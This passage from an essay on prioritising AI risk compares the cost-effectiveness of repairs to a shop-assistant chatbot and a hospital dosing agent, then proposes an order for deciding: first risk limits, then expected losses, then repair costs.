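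An organisation that wants to give high risks extra weight should do so openly. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, passes likelihood × impact through an exponential function that builds in aversion to risk. Anyone who uses only the final score adopts that aversion, perhaps without noticing.

### When the lower risk is cheaper to fix

A ranking by risk shows where the expected loss is, but not where spending would reduce it most. Suppose one team is responsible for both systems and can choose from three repairs.

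| Repair | Cost per year | Share of the system's loss removed | Loss removed per year | Loss removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the shop assistant's replies | $2,000 | 80% | $24,000 | $12 |
| Tighter dose limit on the pump | $4,000 | 50% | about $24,000 | about $6 |
| Pharmacist checks every new rate | $20,000 | 90% | about $44,000 | about $2 |

The dosing agent is the larger risk, but the filter on the shop assistant reduces risk the most for the money. A team that addressed the largest risk first might spend its whole budget on the pharmacist and have none left for the filter.

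Buying repairs in order of value per dollar works well for small sums, but it can fail when one repair takes up much of the budget. With $22,000, a team following this rule would buy the filter and the tighter limit, which remove about $48,000 of expected loss, and could not then afford the pharmacist. The filter and the pharmacist together cost $22,000 and remove about $68,000.

Repairs to the same system also overlap. Once the tighter limit has halved the dosing agent's loss, the pharmacist's check can remove only about $22,000 of it instead of $44,000, which is little more than the check costs. The team therefore has to compare sets of repairs. Brown and Cox list this as a fault of the terrorism formula, because a ranking of risks doesn't show how much each combination of measures would reduce them.

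Uncertainty about the dosing agent matters less for this choice than for the ranking. If the team uses the simulation's mean of $130,000 instead of $49,000, the tighter limit removes about $16 per dollar spent and moves ahead of the filter. The pharmacist still comes last, at about $6 per dollar. The filter and the tighter limit are the best value with either figure, so the team can buy both for $6,000 without settling which system is riskier.

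Ranking by cost assumes that it is acceptable to trade losses in one system against losses in the other. A patient might reasonably object that the money went to preventing insults instead of protecting patients. The filter's $2,000 would not pay for the pharmacist, which partly answers the objection. A full answer also depends on whether the patient's own risk is already low enough, and comparing dollar amounts cannot establish that.

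### Limits first, then losses, then costs

An organisation can take all four problems into account if it makes the decisions in a fixed order.

Before it calculates anything, the organisation should set limits on the risks it will accept, such as a patient's yearly risk of death or the frequency of an attack that kills many people. It should compare each limit with the top of the estimated range, not the middle. If a system exceeds a limit, the organisation cuts the system's authority or switches it off until a repair brings the risk down, wherever the system stands in the ranking. The dosing agent stays within HSE's limit for the public even at the top of its range, if all 5,000 patients share the risk equally. If it exceeded the limit, the hospital could let it propose rates but not send them to the pump.

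Rheinberger and Treich write that regulators with limits on multiple deaths already discard options that exceed the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. They object that such limits have little basis in theory. HSE gives a practical reason for the limits, since weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on the risk that one person can be made to bear. HSE also acknowledges that strict limits can push analysts towards unrealistic worst cases, and then cause needless alarm or expense. The top of the range should therefore be a value that the evidence makes plausible, not the worst that anyone can imagine.

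The team ranks the systems that pass the limits by expected loss, and gives each system's range and the probability that its loss exceeds its neighbour's. The team then repeats the calculation for a well-informed attacker. If the order is still unclear, as it is when the probability is 58%, the team treats the two systems as tied.

The cost of repair then determines what to do first. For the two running cases, the filter and the tighter limit come first. The pharmacist's check is a closer decision, since after those changes it would remove about $22,000 a year in expected loss for $20,000. It is worth buying only if the dosing agent's original expected loss is above about $44,000. Testing how often the pump and the nurse miss a wrong rate could change that decision, so the hospital should run those tests before it hires anyone.
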